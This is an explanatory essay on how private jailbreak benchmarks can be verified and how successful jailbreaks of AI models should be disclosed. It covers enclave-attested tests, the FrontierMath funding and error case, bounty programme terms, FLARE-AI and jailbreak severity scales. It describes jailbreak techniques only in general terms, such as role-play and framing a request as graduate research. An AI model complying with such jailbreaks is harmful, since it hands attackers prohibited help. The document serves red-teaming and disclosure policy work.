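Most readers will never see the private prompts, but the team can print sanitised examples that replace the harmful goal with a harmless one, such as Bisconti and colleagues' poem about baking a cake. Readers can then judge whether the disguise preserves the original request. Authors will naturally pick examples that make their work look good, so it would be better to draw them at random from the committed file. Printing sanitised examples is still risky, because if a prompt works because of its disguise, anyone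 can put the harmful goal back.

### Reviewers and independent runs

Instead of sharing a sample, a team can show everything to named reviewers who agree not to publish the attacks. The reviewers can then check whether the team built its attacks competently, whether it excluded responses for good reasons, and whether its figures follow from its records. Readers have to trust the reviewers, so it matters that the team names them, says what they saw, and lets them publish criticism. The team has to prepare the records and accept some risk of a leak, and the reviewers have to find time for the review.

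A reviewer who only reads records has to trust that the team ran the test properly. An independent evaluator could rerun it with the same prompts to see whether the result holds, or with new ones to see whether it extends to other attacks. Rerunning the test takes more resources than reading records, because the evaluator needs staff, computing power and access to the system.

Two runs can also disagree without either being wrong. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about a mathematics benchmark, gives an example. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when it could use a programming tool, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, got 11% with its own set-up. The difference may come from how each tester prompted and equipped the model. Readers who saw only the 32% could not tell how much it depended on these choices.

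An evaluator can sometimes keep its questions from the developer's staff while using the developer's own system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test that Epoch ran in May 2026 on a Google system for mathematical research. Epoch's staff entered the 48 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system solved 23. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working during the test. But the problems still passed through Google's system, so Epoch had to trust Google not to look at them.

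### What MLCommons offers

Maple and colleagues, who withheld the attacks in version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, write that outsiders should verify results by using retained evidence and independent review, and not rely only on developers' own assurances. MLCommons has kept the attacks, prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for each system, and it offers authorised auditors and researchers access under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. The description of these arrangements does not mention a published hash.

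Keeping the evidence is valuable because an auditor could still find mistakes years later. The review is harder to assess because Maple and colleagues do not name the member organisation or report what it found. A review of the attacks would also not test the benchmark's weakest part, its judge, which wrongly flagged more than a third of safe responses in the team's own check.

A member organisation is not fully independent of MLCommons either. The benchmark's authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Of the companies whose models the team tested, only Google has an employee among the authors. There is no sign that this affected the results, and two of the team's choices make favouritism less likely. The team selected models mainly by download counts, and it tuned its attack settings on three models, including an older one from Google's Gemma family. That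 tuning, if it had any effect, probably made the attacks more effective against Google's models.

MLCommons was less strict when it launched its general safety benchmark. It picked most of the companies itself but also offered sponsors the option of appearing in the public results, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A sponsor that expected a poor grade could therefore decline.

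Knowledge of the attacks may be a bigger problem than favouritism, because an employee who knows which attacks are in the benchmark could help colleagues train a model against them, perhaps without meaning to. Maple and colleagues do not say which authors or members have seen the attacks. MLCommons could publish a list of who has seen them without revealing any prompts. It could also ask someone from an organisation that doesn't sell models to relabel 100 random responses from each of the eight systems, and publish the results. At five minutes per response, this would take one person less than two weeks.

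### Tests inside sealed hardware

If a developer won't hand over its model and a benchmark team won't hand over its prompts, neither can run the test on its own computers. They could trust a third party to run it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running it instead in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Each side can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending in its model or prompts.

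Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version in *Attestable Audits*. Their enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log. The developer also runs the model for customers inside an enclave, so that they can confirm they are using the model that received the published score. Unlike an ordinary audit, this addresses the risk that a company submits a cautious model for testing and sells a different one.

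Schnabl and colleagues tried the testing step on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. To fit the model into the enclave, they had to store its numbers at reduced precision. In a toxicity test, this version gave toxic responses to 2.4% of the prompts, compared with 2.6% for a more precise version on an ordinary graphics processor. On multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the graphics processor cost $0.12 and ran about 110 times as fast. Most of this gap arose because the enclave had no graphics processor, and they expect that newer hardware could cut the cost difference to about fivefold.

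In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such hardware to test a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve set of MLCommons' general safety benchmark that no model had processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts and judged the responses. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first test to protect one organisation's advanced commercial model and another's private benchmark at the same time. They ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of data.

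Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out passages if software in the enclave confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's model depended on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

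The pilot also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation, even though AVERI was testing a Google model. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this setup requires more trust in Google. A test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

They report no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is possible but not how safe the model is. They cite an estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and say the main burden is now negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. They have not yet tried using many connected machines, which the largest models would need.

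Even a perfect attestation would show only that a particular program, run on a particular model and set of prompts, produced a particular result. If the judge is poor or the attacks are weak, that result will be misleading even though the attestation is valid.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in the o3-mini case, shows what can go wrong when a test is hidden. Epoch announced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard problems, nearly all unpublished. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

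In January 2025, Epoch AI explained the arrangement more fully in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, writing that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding or the access, and that it should have negotiated harder.

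OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and there is no public evidence that it did. But readers had assumed that no AI company could see the problems and had no way to find out that one could.

The second failure was errors in the problems themselves, which Epoch used to correct as it found them. At one point it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed, to be cautious, that 10% had errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Epoch released the revised version on June 12. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

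The table shows whether each check would have caught these failures.

| Check | OpenAI's undisclosed access | Errors in the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | No | No |
| Random sample, checked by outside mathematicians | No | Almost certainly |
| Published examples, chosen at random | No | Probably, if readers worked through them |
| Named reviewers | Only if they could read the contract | Only if they solved problems themselves |
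| Independent run | Not directly, but a lower score on new problems would have raised suspicion | Only if someone investigated answers that differed from the key |
| Attested run | No | No |

Checking a random sample would have been a very effective way to reveal the errors. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, ten chosen at random would have included at least one about 98% of the time. Epoch's 2% figure was far too low because it counted only errors that people happened to notice, and people are unlikely to notice errors in problems they cannot see. Auditing FrontierMath is slow, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Checking whether a chatbot's response is harmful is much quicker, so developers of safety benchmarks have less excuse for not having a sample audited.

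Google's blind test had the same weakness. Epoch withheld the 48 problems from the developers, but the problems came from the hardest group of 50, and Epoch corrected or removed 19 of that group a month later. The 48% score therefore came from a faulty test, however carefully Epoch ran it.

None of the technical checks would have directly exposed OpenAI's access. An enclave can only hide prompts from a company that does not already have them, and OpenAI owned these. Epoch could have avoided the issue by briefly stating who paid for the benchmark, who owned the problems and who had seen them. It has since promised to disclose such arrangements from the outset. A benchmark team with private attacks should publish the same information, and an auditor should ask to see the contracts.

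### Scoring benchmarks for reliability

Buyers who can't audit a benchmark themselves might want a rating of how far to trust it, such as BenchRisk, from *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement. Precautions reduce the likelihood, the severity or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the resulting fall in the product of the two.

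For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, restricts such runs, and the researchers estimate that this makes the problem 70% less likely. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points in each of five areas and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

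McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks in areas including longevity, which means how well a benchmark is protected against losing its value over time. Twenty benchmarks, nearly all with public questions, scored 11 or less for longevity, and six of those scored zero. The two highest scorers, AILuminate (75) and the private version of the visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI (52), both use private tests.

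These scores do not measure how many months a public benchmark will remain useful. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks that were at least a year old. Progress on the private ARC-AGI test was slow from 2019 to mid-2024, while scores on the other six rose faster. They say that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions from. Progress on ARC-AGI may also have been slow because its puzzles were harder for models, rather than because they were secret.

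The ratings are subjective, too. Five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The team also included people who had worked on AILuminate, which came first overall. Its high rank may be deserved, since few other benchmarks were designed to inform buyers, but a rating from people with no connection to it would be more credible.

BenchRisk also cannot replace an audit, because McGregor and colleagues rely on public documents and on what benchmark authors tell them, and they do not plan to ask for evidence. If they had rated FrontierMath in November 2024, they could have given it credit for keeping its problems from AI developers.

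## Who should be told about attacks that worked, and when?

Auditors can check a benchmark's private attacks, but only the developers, or sometimes the companies that host their models, can repair the systems that failed. They may be unable to do so if the benchmark team tells them too little about what went wrong. If the team tells the public too soon, attackers can use the weakness before it is fixed. Software security researchers argued over the same problem for years, and most proposals for AI start from the compromise they reached.

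### The compromise in software security

If a researcher found a software fault that let strangers read users' files, supporters of full disclosure wanted the researcher to publish it immediately, because companies often ignored private reports and users couldn't protect themselves from a danger they had never heard of. Companies objected that publishing a fault before a patch existed helped criminals.

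Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company privately, gives it a limited time to fix the fault, and then publishes. If several companies are affected, a neutral organisation can help. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it takes in reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can bury a finding.

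A time limit gives companies a reason to act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for faults in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a fault, then publishes the details even if no fix exists. If the company releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes other institutions that grew up around this practice. Since 1999, a public catalogue has numbered known vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE manages the catalogue and settles disputes over what belongs in it. A common severity score followed in the mid-2000s. Researchers who follow the disclosure process can also show that they acted in good faith, which helps them avoid legal trouble.

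### How jailbreaks differ

A company usually has to reproduce a fault before it can fix it. A software fault tends to appear whenever someone follows the same steps, but a jailbreak may work only once in twenty attempts. An engineer who tries such a prompt once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Checking the repair is even harder, because if the engineer cuts the success rate to 1%, another 59 attempts have a 55% chance of all failing (0.99^59), and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the jailbreak no longer works.

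A single failure may not count as a fault. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is of little use, but a reliable way to get emails past the filter is worth reporting. They also describe how a reporter could exploit this uncertainty to present ordinary mistakes as a scandal, and how a company could exploit it to reject a valid report by claiming, on statistical grounds that nobody else can check, that its system is working normally. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports state how often the unwanted output appears. A benchmark team has already measured this, so its reports should be better than most.

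Jailbreaks also often work on several companies' models. In ADVERSA, a small study by Owiredu-Ashley, the attacker asked for a fake academic abstract and presented the request as graduate research, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in the first round. When different companies' software has the same fault, they can often trace it to a shared component. Models have no comparable list of parts, and Longpre and Appel note that companies build models into products without the public necessarily knowing. A researcher may therefore be unable to identify everyone who needs a warning.

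Fixes are rarely complete. According to Cattell and colleagues, a developer may have to retrain a model, change its design or redefine its purpose, and there is no clear line between a model that attackers can exploit and one they can't. This makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. Researchers who wait for a complete fix may never publish, but if they publish the prompt after a partial fix, attackers may easily reword it to get around the fix. They can reduce this problem by publishing the failure rate at the deadline and keeping the prompt private for longer.

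A company can update a hosted model for everyone at once, which it usually can't do with ordinary software. Users don't need 30 days to install a fix, so a shorter deadline may be reasonable. However, Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't tell which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the problem after the company has fixed it, so the researcher should save dated evidence before sending the report.

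The company that releases an open-weight model can't update copies people have already downloaded, so no disclosure deadline guarantees that most users will have the fix by then. An embargo is still useful if it gives the companies that host those copies time to add filters. Longpre and Appel say reports should also go to hosting services, app developers and distribution platforms.

### When a benchmark tests many systems

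A benchmark team has more people to notify than someone who finds one fault, and more of them have reason to object. Maple and colleagues observe that benchmarks publicly compare systems instead of reporting a single defect. Their jailbreak benchmark for MLCommons scored eleven attacks on eight systems, producing 88 combinations that somebody might dispute.

ADVERSA reports a jailbreak rate of 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Those rates come from five conversations per model, so the difference is one successful jailbreak. Anthropic could reasonably object to a headline saying that Claude was twice as easy to jailbreak.

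Notifying developers before publication can also change how their assistants rank. Suppose two assistants each fail on 10% of prompts, and the team tells both developers which attacks it used. One developer blocks those attacks before the team tests again, and the other doesn't. The first assistant might now fail on 1% of prompts and the second still on 10%. Readers would think the first was much safer, though it might do no better against a new attack. The team can avoid this by publishing the results from before it gave notice and listing any later results separately, with dates.

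MLCommons said its policy on which systems its general safety benchmark would cover was meant to give developers notice and a practice test while keeping the results current. Providers can sometimes keep their results out. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of French-language results, grades three systems and names three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified but don't appear in the report. MLCommons says that such providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but it doesn't say which applied to each.

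Naming the missing systems is better than leaving them out silently, because readers then know that a result is missing. They might suspect that the result was bad, as the theory of disclosure predicts, but there are other possible reasons for leaving it out. The xAI system was a preview version, for example, and the company may not have wanted people to judge the finished product by it.

For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues followed the same policy on notifying providers and naming withheld systems. All eight systems were open-weight, so a provider could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This limit is sensible because a developer that lets anyone download its model has little claim to block publication of what they find. Before publication, MLCommons also sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members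 of its working group and outside experts. Some of the people involved work for AI developers, so every tested provider should get its results at the same time.

Providers may not learn enough to challenge a result or fix the problem. Maple and colleagues think developers should receive a description of the general weakness but not the benchmark's prompts. In the general benchmark, providers get only a grade report for the official test and can't review the cases they failed. MLCommons takes questions about scores by email and says the large number of prompts limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. More prompts do reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they won't help if the judge consistently flags a harmless style of answer. An independent reviewer could examine a sample of the failed cases for the provider without sharing the prompts.

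International standards may eventually settle some of these questions. MLCommons contributed to a joint expert submission on responsible disclosure for ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI, and plans to contribute more. Maple and colleagues don't say what the submission recommended.

### Reporting a jailbreak today

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's collection of attacks on AI has 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

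Many of these channels were set up for conventional security faults and exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's grading. They can't publish without permission, and Anthropic's terms apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

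These agreements can also prevent a researcher from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly permit a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one developer to tell another developer whose model has the same weakness. In the older software security practice, researchers could share a finding privately with affected parties during the embargo. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to be allowed to tell an organization what's wrong with it.

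Companies have a good reason to require secrecy until a jailbreak is fixed, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge. Companies might also want to keep the prompt secret afterwards, in case a reworded version still works. Neither reason justifies forbidding a researcher from ever saying that the jailbreak existed.

Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company opened an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the level of risk. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the company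 fixes the jailbreak that produced them. But Anthropic could keep the model's answers secret and still let researchers discuss the jailbreak in general terms.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's exclusion is partial. Longpre and colleagues found that its programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports about prohibited content elsewhere. Google says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark a response as unsafe but could not describe the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. If Google is right that repairs take a long time, researchers should give it longer deadlines, but it would still need a way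 to receive detailed reports.

SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A report this serious should have had a human reply, though one case doesn't establish how the company treats reports in general.

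Personal contacts are of limited help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without contacts also face a legal risk, because testing for harmful output breaks most developers' usage rules. Some post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can find them before the developer fixes them.

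### Proposals for a shared system

Cattell and colleagues proposed extending coordinated disclosure from security vulnerabilities to what they call flaws, meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would have to describe that purpose and those limits in detail. An automated process would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The panel could help a benchmark team if a developer argued that its model didn't need to refuse some of the test requests. A developer could try to avoid criticism by defining its model's purpose narrowly, so Cattell and colleagues would also let the definition expand to cover common uses the developer hadn't foreseen.

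Longpre and Appel summarise a later paper by 34 authors that also calls for legal protection for researchers. A company would publish rules for testing its systems and promise not to take legal action against anyone who followed them. This matters to benchmark teams, whose tests may involve thousands of harmful requests. The paper proposes a standard report listing the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected and decide when the public should be told.

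Longpre and colleagues have built part of this system, an online form called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting their reports. Other reporters fill in between six and 30 fields, then choose which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report.

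FLARE-AI's reporting form could save a great deal of work. Its developers, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. But when they released the demonstration version in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. The developers also haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

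Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would check researchers' identities, grade jailbreaks by a published standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant governments at once. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund provided by the companies. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

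Customers and regulators would find those statistics useful, but the clearing house would have two problems that FLARE-AI largely avoids. It would need to store working attacks while companies fixed the flaws, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. The clearing house would also depend on money from the companies whose failures it graded. Governments could contribute, or companies could pay a fixed fee regardless of their grades.

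In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to limit their confidentiality agreements to prompts and harmful outputs, publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year round. They also want independent experts to hear appeals against a company's grading. The company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the experts, and the company would publish how often this happens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the pair want the companies to disclose how much they use it.

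The Washington think tank CNAS wants two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to take in reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and authorise publication. These agencies could handle dangerous material and run tests that most researchers can't. But researchers might not want the government to decide what they can publish, and some would hesitate to give working attacks to an intelligence agency.

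### Grading the danger

Companies and officials need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is before they can agree on a deadline. Software security has a common severity score, but the June dispute over Fable 5 showed that AI had no equivalent. After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

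Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

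A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the capability gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

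The zero rule is reasonable, but it favours Anthropic's side of the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic had argued that weaker models could provide everything Amazon's researchers obtained. If graders accepted that, they would have to score the jailbreak as CJS-0, and the floor wouldn't help because that score is the bottom of the scale. Graders would therefore need to try the technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

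The rule could also let companies use each other's failures to excuse their own. Suppose two rival models can each find a dangerous vulnerability, but only when jailbroken. If graders count a jailbroken rival as an existing tool, each developer can say that its own model gives attackers nothing new, and neither jailbreak will look serious. Graders could prevent this by comparing each model with what attackers can do without jailbreaking any model.

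A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This fairly describes the immediate danger, but it lets a company lower a jailbreak's severity score by making its finder sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone else may still find the technique independently, particularly if it took the first person only an afternoon.

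Dismissing the scale just because a developer drafted it would be unfair. Anthropic knows its own safeguards well, the floor prevents graders from arguing a high score down, and the partners included Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic has also asked for criticism. The greater concern is who grades the jailbreaks. An independent group could test the scale by having Anthropic and outside experts grade the same 20 jailbreaks separately and comparing their scores.

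CNAS had already proposed its own four axes. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
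| Does it work through long conversations and tasks? | Partly covered by breadth | Depth |

The CNAS and Anthropic proposals largely agree on what makes a jailbreak dangerous, including that it is less dangerous if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. CNAS's axes apply to any kind of harm, while Anthropic's cover only cybersecurity. CNAS offers no scoring method, but it would have government agencies do the assessment.

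Neither proposal has a separate axis for how often a jailbreak succeeds. A benchmark team can supply that figure, and can also help measure breadth by counting how many of its requests and categories a technique worked on. The team usually can't measure capability gain, because its judge only checks whether an answer is prohibited. An expert would have to compare the answers with what attackers can already find or do.

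### One benchmark, three attacks

Suppose the invented team turns its prompts into a benchmark and tests four hosted assistants and one open-weight model. It finds three techniques that work, and each calls for a different disclosure plan.

The first attack is a well-known kind of role-play, so an embargo would protect nobody. The team sends every developer its own results, with the version and date of the test, and allows two weeks for corrections, such as pointing out that the team tested an outdated version. The team then publishes the failure rates. It may withhold the technique's name, but only to avoid contaminating the test.

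The second technique is new and works on two of the hosted assistants. The team repeats the successful prompts to measure how often they work, and checks the answers by hand. The team reads a bounty programme's terms before submitting anything, because an agreement with one company could prevent it from warning the others. It sends the same report to all four companies on the same day. The two companies whose assistants resisted the attack should also be told, since a slightly different version might work. CERT/CC could help coordinate if the companies were slow to respond.

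The team gives companies 45 days, half of Project Zero's usual limit, because they can update hosted models without waiting for users. It allows one short extension if a company can show it is working on a fix. At the deadline, the team publishes the original failure rates, the results of any re-test and a general description of the weakness. It keeps the prompts private for as long as reworded versions still work. If the technique could help with a major cyberattack or a weapon, the team also tells a government testing body on the first day. The team's report should include a comparison with what weaker models can do.

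The third technique is also new, but it works on the open-weight model. The team tells the model's developer and the main companies that host it. It also tells the developers of the hosted assistants, in case their assistants share the weakness. The embargo gives the hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to prepare a better version. The team would name the model when it publishes most failure rates, because businesses that run their own copies need to know they are affected. For weapons, it could follow MLCommons and publish only a combined rate for all the systems. It might have to keep the attack itself private indefinitely.

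A team should say in its paper whom it told, when it told them and what the recipients did. The phrase "responsible disclosure" is not enough, because its meaning varies. In software security it usually means telling the company first, but Owiredu-Ashley uses it to explain what he withheld from ADVERSA. Keeping a prompt out of a paper doesn't help a developer fix anything. A team might reasonably notify nobody if all its attacks were already well known or if nobody still maintained the model. It should give that reason in the paper, because readers can often check it.
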